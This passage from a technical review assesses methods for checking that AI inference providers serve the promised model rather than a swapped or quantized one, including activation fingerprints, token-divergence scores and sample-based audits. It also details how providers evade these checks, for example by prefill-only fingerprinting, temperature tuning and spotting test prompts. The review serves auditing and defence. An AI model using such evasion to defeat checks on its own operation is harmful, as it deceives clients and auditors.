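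At that pace, collecting 3,200 samples from one provider would take about 27 years. The approach therefore suits markets, where a provider weighs fines against savings, but not the case Cankaya studies, in which rival states monitor each other's AI computing and a state obeys the rules only if it is likely to be caught breaking them.

False positives also limit this scheme, because an honest provider that is wrongly flagged loses its whole stake. Lin and Zhang show that the share of income honest providers lose to mistakes depends on the ratio of the audit's false-positive rate to its detection rate. Holding payments for longer allows fewer audits but raises the loss from each mistake by the same factor. If honest providers will accept losing 1% of their income to mistakes, and audits catch 90% of cheating, the false-positive rate must be 0.9% or less. TAO's honest runs put an upper limit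 of about 0.3% on the false-positive rate, which would meet that requirement, at least under the conditions of those tests.

### The committee, the challengers and the wait

TAO's committee decides by majority vote, which refereed delegation was meant to avoid. If 20% of the people eligible for a committee are dishonest and the coordinator draws seven at random, dishonest members form a majority 3.3% of the time. With 21 members, this falls to 0.1%. Larger committees are practical because each member runs only one operator. These figures assume that members act independently, but a provider that controls many accounts could enter all of them in the draw.

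In a dispute, TAO pays its members a fixed fee whatever they decide, which gives them no reason to favour either side or to do the work carefully. In a random audit, they receive a fee if they clear the provider and a share of the penalty if they convict it. Yao and colleagues require only that both payments exceed the cost of the work. If seven members split half of a $10 penalty, each gets 71 cents for a conviction. If the fee for clearing the provider is 5 cents, a member who cares only about money will convict. Making the two payments equal would remove this bias.

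Challengers need GPUs comparable to the provider's, because they must run the whole model before they can dispute a result. In FP32, which TAO's tests used, a model with 70 billion weights needs 280 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least four 80-gigabyte GPUs. Most clients would have to depend on other companies with such machines, which may be the provider's competitors or business partners.

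Allen and colleagues also note that optimistic protocols work only if everyone who may dispute a result can see its input. A client with a confidential prompt would have to either reveal it to strangers or limit challenges to verifiers it trusts, which would leave fewer people to catch a false answer.

The last drawback is delay. The client receives the answer at once, but the answer becomes final only when the challenge window closes. A short window may not give challengers time to run the model, while a long one delays the provider's payment. Dishonest challengers can prolong the wait by opening disputes one after another, though each dispute costs them a deposit. Conway and colleagues calculate that with $m$ verifiers, the worst-case delay is the time to run the program plus the time for $m-1$ full disputes. The delay matters little to a client that can wait, such as one labelling a large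 set of documents overnight. If a client acts on an answer immediately and the answer proves false, the client may receive compensation, but the protocol cannot undo the action.

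## Detecting swapped or quantized models from internal activations

In a TAO dispute, the provider may have to send hundreds of megabytes of tensors. Attaching an activation fingerprint to every answer takes less data. The fingerprint summarises the model's activations, the values computed inside the model, often in only a few bytes per token. Most fingerprints summarise the last hidden state, a list of numbers that the final layer produces for each token and from which the model computes the logits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers.

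To check an answer, the verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in a single prefill pass to get the hidden states for all the tokens. It then computes its own fingerprint and compares it with the provider's. Because the verifier uses the provider's text instead of generating its own, near-ties between tokens can't make the two runs produce different answers.

### How TOPLOC builds a fingerprint

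*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint developed at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on other people's GPUs. Storing the full hidden states for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B would take 6.7 terabytes, so TOPLOC keeps only the 128 values furthest from zero, and their positions, for every 32 new tokens.

Changing the order of addition causes smaller relative differences in large values than in small ones. A transformer builds its hidden state by adding each layer's output to a running total, and a small value in that total is often what remains when two large numbers nearly cancel. In bfloat16, numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so one GPU may compute 100.5 where another computes 100. Subtracting 100 then gives 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second, while adding 100 gives totals that differ by only about 0.25%.

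Ong and colleagues tested this on 2,000 queries to Llama 3.1 8B. For each query, they took the 4,096 activations at the 2,048th generated token and compared their exponents (the powers of two that set their size) in generation and in the check. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations and 91.5% of all 4,096. About 16,000 of the 8.2 million pairs had exponents at least 100 apart, typically because one run had produced an exact zero, and nearly all of these were in the smaller half of the activations.

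Storing each position in four bytes and each value in two would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC cuts this to 258 by sending a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. A small example with two points shows how it works. Suppose the fingerprint must record the value 5 at position 1 and the value 2 at position 3. If we keep only remainders after division by 11, the polynomial

$$P(x) = 4x + 1$$

fits both, because $P(1)=5$ and $P(3)=13$, which leaves a remainder of 2. The provider sends only the coefficients, 4 and 1. A verifier whose own largest values are at positions 1 and 3 recovers 5 and 2. If one of them is at position 6 instead, the verifier gets $P(6)=25$, which leaves a remainder of 3, a meaningless number.

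The real polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The other two bytes hold a divisor that the provider uses to shrink the positions to 16 bits, chosen so that no two positions end up the same. The total is about 8 bytes per token.

The verifier finds its own 128 largest values, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results. A bfloat16 number has an exponent of 8 bits and a mantissa (the digits after the leading 1) of 7 bits, which can be read as a number from 0 to 127. The check fails if any of these limits is exceeded:

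- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- Where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average.
- The median of those mantissa differences is more than 8.

A position that is only on the verifier's list gives a meaningless number, which almost always counts as an exponent mismatch.

### Which changes TOPLOC detects

Ong and colleagues compared honest runs on different hardware and software, then tried dishonest ones. In some of these, the provider added a hidden instruction to the prompt. The worst honest cases and the best dishonest ones were far apart:

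| Difference between the provider's run and the verifier's | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU (one A100, or one or two RTX 4090s) | at most 20 |
| Attention kernel | at most 28 |
| Hidden instruction: "Always praise tacos." | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin mix | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

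Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy at detecting changes of model, prompt or precision, with no false positives. The results for models and prompts are convincing, as long as the fingerprint comes from the run that produced the answer. The absence of false positives is weaker evidence, because they set the thresholds after studying the errors in some of the same honest runs.

The precision result covers only a comparison of bfloat16 with FP32. When the provider used bfloat16 and the verifier used FP32, the mantissas differed by at least 27,892 on average, far above the limit of 256. This case is easy to detect because rounding an FP32 number to bfloat16 shifts its mantissa by about 16,000 on the same scale, which is enough by itself to fail the check. A provider that quantizes the weights can still produce hidden states in bfloat16, and the verifier then has no difference in format to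 detect.

In preliminary experiments, Ong and colleagues could distinguish FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, from bfloat16, but only by a small margin. They suggest the test may be reliable only when both sides use the same device and attention kernel. They did not test compressed KV caches, and they expect minor prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's thresholds, which are the same for all models, fail to catch small deviations such as quantization. TOPLOC's own figures suggest that its limit of 38 mismatches is too loose for some models. The limit has to leave room for differences between attention kernels, which caused up to 28 mismatches. But in the tests of different models, honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B had at most 13, and those of INTELLECT-1 had at most 8. A quantized INTELLECT-1 could have four times as many mismatches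 as the worst of those honest runs and still pass.

TOPLOC's fingerprint contains enough information to detect even an FP8 KV cache. Karvonen and colleagues did this by treating TOPLOC's errors as a continuous score and fitting a threshold to it. Like TAO's thresholds, this one must be calibrated separately for each model.

### Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues also propose a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. It uses all the values in a hidden state instead of only the largest:

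1. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$. It has $k$ rows and $D$ columns, where $D$ is the length of the hidden state and $k$ is much smaller, for example 8. The rows are at right angles to one another.
2. The provider multiplies its hidden state $a$ by the matrix and sends the short vector $f = Pa$.
3. The verifier computes its own hidden state $\hat a$ in a prefill pass, and from it $\hat f = P\hat a$.
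4. The score is the distance between the two short vectors, $d = \lVert f-\hat f\rVert_2$. The verifier averages the scores of several tokens and flags the provider if the average is too high.

The method relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984 which shows that random projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors. If the rows of $P$ have length 1, the average over random choices of $P$ is

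$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(a-\hat a)\rVert_2^2 = \frac{k}{D}\,\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2$$

A larger gap between the hidden states tends to produce a larger gap between the short vectors. For one token, the squared distance between the short vectors typically differs from its average by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 50% for $k=8$ and 25% for $k=32$. Using more tokens reduces this variation.

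The hardest model in their tests was Qwen3-30B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different weights. This may be why its honest runs varied more. The table gives the ordinary AUC and, after the slash, the AUC restricted to false-positive rates below 1%:

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache |
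|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 / 0.666 | 0.921 / 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 / 0.985 | 0.951 / 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.984 / 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.998 |

Karvonen and colleagues' main claim is that Activation-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. A verifier that can tolerate only a few false accusations needs four tokens.

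The stricter figures, measured below a 1% false-positive rate, are also more trustworthy. The ordinary AUC was about 0.85 even for a provider that had only used the wrong random seed. The seed doesn't affect the activations for a given text, so the AUC should have been 0.5, the level of chance. Karvonen and colleagues explain that their honest runs came from several GPU set-ups while each dishonest provider used only one, so a detector can partly learn to recognise the hardware. On the stricter measure, the wrong seed scored 0.507.

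### What fingerprints cost

To compare the two fingerprints, Karvonen and colleagues gave the verifier 32 tokens at a time and varied how many of them carried a fingerprint and how many numbers each fingerprint contained. They then looked for the fewest bytes per token that would detect an FP8 KV cache, counting one byte for each number sent. Each cell gives Activation-DiFR first and TOPLOC second:

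| AUC below 1% false positives | Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 and verifier on H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.41 | 0.22 / 0.44 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.31 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.38 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

Activation-DiFR needs about half as many bytes as TOPLOC when the hardware matches, and its advantage is usually larger when it does not. But the choice of hardware affects the amount of data needed more than the choice of fingerprint does. To reach an AUC of 0.999 on the Qwen model, Activation-DiFR needs one number from each of nine tokens if both sides use H200s, but eight numbers from each of 29 tokens, or about 26 times as much data, if the provider uses an A100.

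Even 7.25 bytes per token is manageable. A billion tokens would produce about 7 gigabytes of fingerprints, compared with 8 terabytes for the full hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. With mismatched hardware, short answers are a bigger problem than storage because they may contain too few tokens to reach a verdict.

Making the fingerprints slows the provider only slightly. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used TOPLOC while training a model with 32 billion weights on text generated by strangers' GPUs. The software built the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU kept working, which slowed generation by about 1%. The paper states that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation, whereas Karvonen and colleagues give a figure of three to five times for prefill. The figures probably differ because the first reflects how long one answer takes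 and the second reflects the total output of a busy server.

### SVIP and forged fingerprints

An earlier method, *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), doesn't require the client to run the large model. A marketplace operator trains small neural networks to perform a made-up task using the hidden states of one particular model. The provider passes its hidden states through one of these networks and returns a vector of about 4 kilobytes per query. The client runs another small network on the vector and checks whether the result matches a label calculated from the prompt. The networks should do the task well only if the right model produced the hidden states.

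Without further protection, a provider could skip running the model and search directly for a vector that gives the right label. This attack worked 99.9% of the time, so Sun and colleagues make the label depend on a secret that only the client and the operator know. SVIP then wrongly rejected an honest provider on 3.5% of queries on average, and accepted a smaller model on fewer than 3%. Combining the results of 30 queries makes both errors very rare.

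However, a provider that has collected a few hundred examples under one secret can train an adapter, a small network that makes the substitute model's hidden states resemble the promised model's. The operator must therefore change the secret every 400 to 600 queries and eventually retrain the networks, which takes under an hour and a half on one GPU. Clients also have to trust the operator. The tests covered only models of at most 7 billion weights substituted for models of 13 to 70 billion, which is a much cruder change than quantization.

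TOPLOC has no secret to protect, because the verifier runs the model and knows what the values should be. Ong and colleagues say SVIP's messages are far larger than TOPLOC's, at 20 kilobytes per token. But Sun and colleagues' own figure for SVIP is 4 kilobytes per query, which would be about 8 bytes per token for a 500-token exchange, the same as TOPLOC's.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a more recent scheme that also addresses forgery. The provider commits to activations from throughout the network, and the verifier tests them along random paths against the agreed weights. The paper distinguishes a provider that submits the real activations of a model needing less compute from one that takes that model's output and constructs activations to fit the agreed model. It treats the second as the more capable opponent because that provider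 knows the weights and can work backwards from them.

### Processing a text is not the same as choosing it

A provider can pass a fingerprint check without forging anything. Suppose a client pays for a 70-billion-weight model:

1. The provider generates the answer with an 8-billion-weight model.
2. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the 70-billion-weight model in one prefill pass.
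3. It makes the fingerprint from the hidden states of that pass and sends it with the answer.

The verifier runs the same pass and gets nearly the same hidden states. The match may be closer than an honest provider's, because an honest provider's values come from decode. The fingerprint shows that the large model processed this text, but not that the large model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues call this proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation.

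A provider could also exploit this gap without swapping models. It could write an advertisement into the answer by hand and get a perfect score, or generate an answer with the hidden taco instruction and then leave the instruction out of the second pass. TOPLOC's results for altered prompts and models, and Activation-DiFR's results for quantization, therefore apply only to providers that fingerprint the run that produced the answer. SVIP has a larger gap because it summarises only the prompt's hidden states, so a provider could process the prompt with the right model and write the whole answer with another.

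Karvonen and colleagues argue that the trick defeats its own purpose, because the provider still has to run the correct model and use the computation and memory it hoped to save. For memory this is mostly right. A provider that uses 4-bit weights to save space would still need access to the full 140 gigabytes, although one full copy could make fingerprints for many quantized copies.

By the paper's own throughput figures, however, the fraud saves more than half the compute. A prefill pass takes between 0.2 and 0.33 of the compute needed to generate an answer with the large model, and the small model adds about 0.11, for a total of between 0.31 and 0.44.

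Some honest providers can also cut their costs with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together and replaces any it rejects. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this makes inference two to three times faster without changing the probabilities of the answers. On these rough figures, a dishonest provider would gain little over a competitor that uses speculative decoding well.

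Real providers have nevertheless found the fraud worthwhile. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network that paid participants for the amount of text they generated to train a model, at a higher rate for the largest producers. The network fingerprinted each token with a single 4-byte number, a randomly weighted sum of the 32 largest activations after coarse rounding, and the verifier checked 16 tokens per text. Templar Research put the chance of guessing all 16 fingerprints at about one in $2^{148}$, assuming that every possible sum is equally likely. But sums of random terms cluster around zero, so always answering zero would succeed with a probability of at least about one in $2^{100}$.

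Some participants passed the fingerprint check while generating text with a smaller model, using the correct one only for the prefill pass. Others passed it after changing the first few tokens of an answer to reveal the solution, which made the rest of the answer much shorter.

engy, a marketplace that serves open models from consumer GPUs, also attaches a TOPLOC fingerprint to every response. It publishes a Merkle root of each model's exact quantized weights. A verifier needs this information because, as Liu and Tsai found, a common label such as "Q4_K_M" does not settle how each tensor was quantized. engy advertises proof that the model a client pays for is the model that ran, which is more than a fingerprint alone can establish. It is also introducing audits that recompute randomly chosen matrix multiplications, but a provider could take correct multiplications from a second pass too.

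The two training projects added checks on the tokens themselves. The verifier's prefill pass gives the probability that the correct model assigns to each token the provider sent. Jaghouar and colleagues expected most of these probabilities to be near 1, and treated a second cluster near 0 as a sign that a smaller model had generated the text. They also rejected an answer if the token that ended it had a probability of 0.1 or less, because a provider could otherwise save computation by stopping early.

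Templar Research looked mainly at the 10th percentile of the probabilities, both over the whole answer and over its opening. Honest answers sometimes failed this test, so Templar penalised participants only when a large share of their answers failed, but it immediately banned them for about two hours after a single failed fingerprint.

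## Detecting swapped or quantized models from the output text

A provider can make a perfect activation fingerprint for text that a different model wrote. Karvonen and colleagues detect this with a second test, Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), which checks whether the agreed model would have chosen the tokens in the answer. The provider runs its usual software and sends only the answer, but both sides must know the random seed.

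### Scoring each token

The seed fixes the noise that many engines add to the logits, so if two parties with the same seed and settings pick different tokens, their logits must differ.

The verifier gets its own logits for every position from one prefill pass. It adds the same noise and finds the token $\hat t$ that it would have picked. If the provider sent the token $t^*$, the score is

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

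This is how far the provider's token falls short of the verifier's own choice, and it is zero when the two are the same.

Suppose the text so far is "The sky was", the temperature is 1, and the model has only three tokens to choose from:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Noise | Sum | Score if the provider sent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0 |
| grey | 4.20 | 0.88 | 5.08 | 0.02 |
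| green | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 4.40 |

The verifier would have picked "blue". But if the provider's GPU computed a logit of 4.23 for "grey" instead of 4.20, the sum would be 5.11, and an honest provider would send "grey". The score of 0.02 indicates a harmless near-tie, since Cooper and colleagues found that the gap between the top two logits typically shifts by about 0.06 between GPUs. Rounding could not explain a provider sending "green", whose logit would have to be 4.4 higher for it to be picked.

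A verifier needs the seed to find "green" suspicious. The token's logit gives it a probability of about 1.2%, so an honest provider using different random numbers would send it about once in 80 tries.

Many services also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. If the verifier's settings exclude the provider's token, the score is infinite. This occasionally happens to honest providers when rounding moves a token across the cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap scores at a high percentile of the scores from honest runs. The verifier then averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on honest runs. A well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

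The provider and the verifier must turn the seed into noise the same way. vLLM's sampling code is public and lets clients set a seed for each request, so a verifier can copy it. A provider with its own sampling code would have to share it. The client should choose the seed, because otherwise a provider could try many seeds and report the one that best fits a short answer.

Some engines, including the library from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, draw one random number between 0 and 1 instead of adding noise to the logits. Each token gets a range as wide as its probability, and the engine picks the token whose range contains the number. In the example, "blue" would cover the range from 0 to 0.681 and "grey" the range from 0.681 to 0.988. Honest machines would all pick "blue" if the draw were 0.3, but they might disagree if it were 0.680, which is close to the boundary. Karvonen and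 colleagues propose a score for this method too, based on how easily a small error could move the draw into the range of the provider's token.

### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model, they generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts in each of nine configurations, or up to about a million tokens in each. The verifier ran vLLM on one H200 with 16-bit weights and a temperature of 1. Five of the configurations were honest: the verifier's own set-up, four H200s, one A100, four A100s, and Hugging Face's library in place of vLLM. The other four ran on one H200, with 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed.

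In most honest runs, at least 98% of the tokens matched the verifier's choice. The match rate was 92% to 93% with 4-bit weights and 96% to 97% with an FP8 KV cache. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because at many positions one token has nearly all the probability. A matching token scores zero whichever model produced it, so all the evidence comes from the few tokens that differ. Token-DiFR therefore needs hundreds or thousands of tokens, while an activation fingerprint may need only a handful.

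The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, again the hardest of the three models. Each cell gives the ordinary AUC and then the AUC at false-positive rates below 1%:

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 |
| 300 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 |
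| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Karvonen and colleagues' main claim is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That AUC covers all false-positive rates, and a verifier that can tolerate few false accusations would want closer to 1,000 tokens. Detecting an FP8 KV cache took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens on the two smaller models and may take up to 10,000 on the larger one. Storing the weights in FP8 changed the scores by about as much as an FP8 cache did.

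These figures are for tokens drawn at random from many answers. A single answer of the same length may contain less evidence, for example if it is mostly a quotation, where the next token is usually predictable. But a check of 10,000 tokens costs only a few cents, since generating a million tokens costs a few dollars.

### When honest runs differ as much as dishonest ones

For the two smaller models, the test worked almost as well when the threshold had to allow for every honest set-up as when it allowed only for the verifier's own. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, some honest runs differed from the verifier as much as dishonest ones did:

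| Run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that matched | Average score | 99th percentile of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Honest, Hugging Face's library | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FP8 KV cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 |

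The run at a temperature of 1.1 was closer to the verifier's results than the honest A100 run. Any threshold loose enough to accept the A100 run also accepted the one at the wrong temperature, and even 10,000 tokens gave an AUC no better than chance at low false-positive rates. When Karvonen and colleagues based the threshold only on honest runs from the same kind of set-up as the provider's, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the wrong temperature, because honest scores were then almost all zero and even a small effect was detectable.

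Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model because those runs differed from the verifier as much as an FP8 cache would. Including them made the FP8 cache hard to detect. 4-bit weights remained easy to detect, although their average score in the table is lower than that of the Hugging Face run. This is probably because the averages leave out tokens that the verifier's settings exclude. Such tokens made up 1.1% of the tokens from 4-bit weights but only 0.2% of those from Hugging Face's library. They leave it to users to decide whether a difference between two honest programs is acceptable. A client who wants to detect small changes has to specify the software and hardware in the contract.

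Averaging can also hide rare faults. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked one of the two most likely tokens at random, regardless of their logits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores failed to detect the bug when the threshold allowed for mixed hardware. Ignoring all scores below the 99.99th percentile detected it with an AUC of 1 from 10,000 tokens. They recommend computing several such statistics, since each takes almost no extra computation once the verifier has the scores.

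### Cross-entropy

If a provider doesn't let clients set the seed, the simplest alternative is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens in the answer, where $p$ is the probability the verifier's model assigns to the provider's token. For Llama 3.1 8B, cross-entropy averaged about 0.51 in honest runs, 0.53 with an FP8 KV cache, 0.56 with 4-bit weights and 0.62 at a temperature of 1.1. Quantization raises it because quantization errors lead the provider to choose tokens that are unlikely under the original model.

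Cross-entropy needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization. But it detects temperature changes well, including a temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B that Token-DiFR missed with mixed hardware. Even when the provider is honest, a list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random numbers, so the verifier must calibrate on similar prompts.

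Its main weakness is that many different models can have the same average. Suppose the agreed model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The cross-entropy of honest answers is then

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx 0.80$$

If a provider's model picks the same tokens with probabilities of 0.72, 0.144 and 0.136, it also averages 0.80, even though it picks the third token one-third more often than it should.

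A dishonest provider can produce such a match deliberately by lowering the temperature, which offsets the rise in cross-entropy from quantization. Karvonen and colleagues lowered it to 0.89 for 4-bit weights and 0.96 for an FP8 KV cache. Detection by cross-entropy fell to near chance, while Token-DiFR still worked well. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 4-bit attack lowered the average cross-entropy too far, to 0.46 compared with 0.51 for the honest model. A detector that also flagged unusually low values might have caught the attack, but a provider could avoid that by tuning the temperature more carefully.

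### Comparing samples of answers

Other tests compare the provider's answers with answers that the verifier generates itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token or character. They then calculate

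$$\text{distance} = A_{\text{ref}} + A_{\text{service}} - 2A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the average agreement among the trusted answers, $A_{\text{service}}$ the average among the service's answers, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ the average between the two groups. If the models are the same, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose trusted answers agree with one another at 12 of 50 positions, the service's answers at 20, and answers from different groups at 11. The distance is then 12 + 20 − 22 = 10. The verifier can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to find out how often so large a distance arises by chance.

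With 250 answers of 50 tokens from each side, the test caught a typical change 77.4% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%. It detected 4-bit and 8-bit weights well but was poor at distinguishing FP16 from FP32, a difference few clients would care about. Most services return text rather than tokens, and the test was less sensitive when it compared characters. With characters, it still caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between Llama models.

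In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One prompt asked the models to continue an encyclopedia entry that cited a book. Three answers from Perplexity's service all gave the publisher and year as "St. Martin's Press, 1988", while the trusted copy's answers varied. This lack of variety suggests different sampling settings as much as different weights.

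The test needs only samples from a trusted source, so it also works for closed models if the developer's own service supplies the samples. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used it on three unofficial resellers of such models and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a reseller is faithful, because the result covers only the sampled answers.

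*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each of 100 prompts, the verifier also generates 100 answers with its own copy of the model. It scores every answer by the average logarithm of the ranks its model gives the tokens. An answer whose three tokens rank first, first and third would score $(0+0+1.10)/3$, or about 0.37. The verifier then finds where the service's score falls among its own 100 scores for that prompt. If the models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly over the 100 prompts. A quantized model picks more low-ranked tokens, so its positions tend to bunch towards one end.

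Zhu and colleagues also tested providers that use a substitute model for only some requests. They averaged the detection rate over every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. A test that raised only false alarms would score about 0.05 on this measure, and an ideal one nearly 1. They gave both tests the same budget of 100 answers from the service:

| Model | 4-bit weights: rank test / equality test | 8-bit weights: rank test / equality test |
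|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 / 0.21 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.13 / 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.09 |

Neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights on Gemma or Mistral, and results on Llama were only slightly better. Gao and colleagues had more success detecting them, probably in part because they used more and longer answers and a higher temperature. The rank test used 100 answers of up to 30 tokens, or about 3,000 tokens, which is similar to what Token-DiFR needs to detect an FP8 cache. The seed therefore seems to make each token much more informative, although the two studies used different models and 8-bit formats. With Token-DiFR, the verifier also doesn't have to generate 10,000 answers.

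Both tests also raised false alarms more often than the expected 5% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same weights on an A100 and an A6000, the rank test flagged a difference in 6% to 9% of trials and the equality test in 8% to 14%. The equality test also flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

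### IRIS and random strings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, published in July 2026, introduces IRIS, a test that prompts a service for random output, such as 16 random bits or eight random digits. Language models produce biased output when prompted for randomness, and the biases differ from model to model. IRIS trains a classifier on replies from known models, using 179 features such as the frequency of each digit and the length of runs of repeated digits. Its errors fall roughly exponentially as the number of replies grows, so a small pilot can estimate how many queries an audit will need.

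On six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, IRIS distinguished one model from another with an AUC of about 0.99 using a single reply. With eight replies, its AUC was close to 1, compared with 0.993 for the equality test and 0.73 for the rank test. All three tests used IRIS's prompts, which put the rank test at a disadvantage because it was designed for ordinary questions.

IRIS can also detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations with commercial models where 30% of replies came from a substitute, audits of 80 queries caught the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models tested. In the other 54 pairs, the two models behaved too similarly, often because they came from the same family.

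Quantization was easier to detect in larger models. With 4-bit weights, 35% of replies from the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 looked unlike those of the 16-bit version. The share rose to 74% at 1.7 billion weights and 100% at 4 billion. By comparison, two runs of the same 16-bit model differed in at most 3% of replies.

The evidence that 8-bit weights can be detected is weaker. The mixed results for 8-bit Llama-3 came from a classifier that read ordinary text, not random strings. In IRIS's audit of real providers, the AUC for telling an 8-bit provider of Llama 3.3 70B from a 16-bit one was between 0.68 and 0.74, but it was 0.67 for two providers that both advertised 8-bit weights. Two providers of Mistral Nemo that both advertised 8-bit weights were perfectly distinguishable. So IRIS can show that two services differ, but not that the number of bits is the reason.

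### Spot checks and providers that behave well only when tested

At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise, so Token-DiFR needs no seed, and the score is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of the provider's token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this score to check five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per service. They compared the results with their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit runs. Groq's score fell between the scores of the 16-bit model with and without an FP8 cache. Silicon Flow's score was near that of the model with 8-bit weights, and Silicon Flow advertised 8-bit weights.

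The other three, Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra, differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score in a spot check is therefore a reason to compare the exact prompts before accusing a provider of quantization.

Spot checks at a temperature of zero leave most of the sampling process untested. Gao and colleagues point out that greedy decoding only shows whether the most likely token is the same at each position. A provider would pass even if it used the wrong temperature for all other requests, or if it ran the agreed model only for requests at a temperature of zero and a cheaper model for the rest.

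A provider can evade any test it can recognise. The equality test repeats each prompt about ten times, which is unusual in normal traffic, and IRIS's requests for random digits are even more conspicuous. A simple text classifier recognised all 13 plainly worded requests for random output and three of four reworded ones. Hiding the random bits inside a made-up device log defeated a filter that looked for bare strings of bits in the replies, and IRIS could still identify the models. IRIS's designers concede that a provider that understands a prompt's purpose could still evade the test. Zhu and colleagues make their test harder to recognise by asking each ordinary question only once, but they did not try it against a provider that knows how it works.

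Shared seeds are a better defence because they let a verifier check ordinary traffic. A client can set a seed on every request, keep the answers and decide later which ones to check, so the provider cannot tell which requests will be checked. If a single answer is long enough to reveal cheating, the formula for random audits gives the chance of catching the provider. About 1,000 tokens may be enough to detect 4-bit weights.

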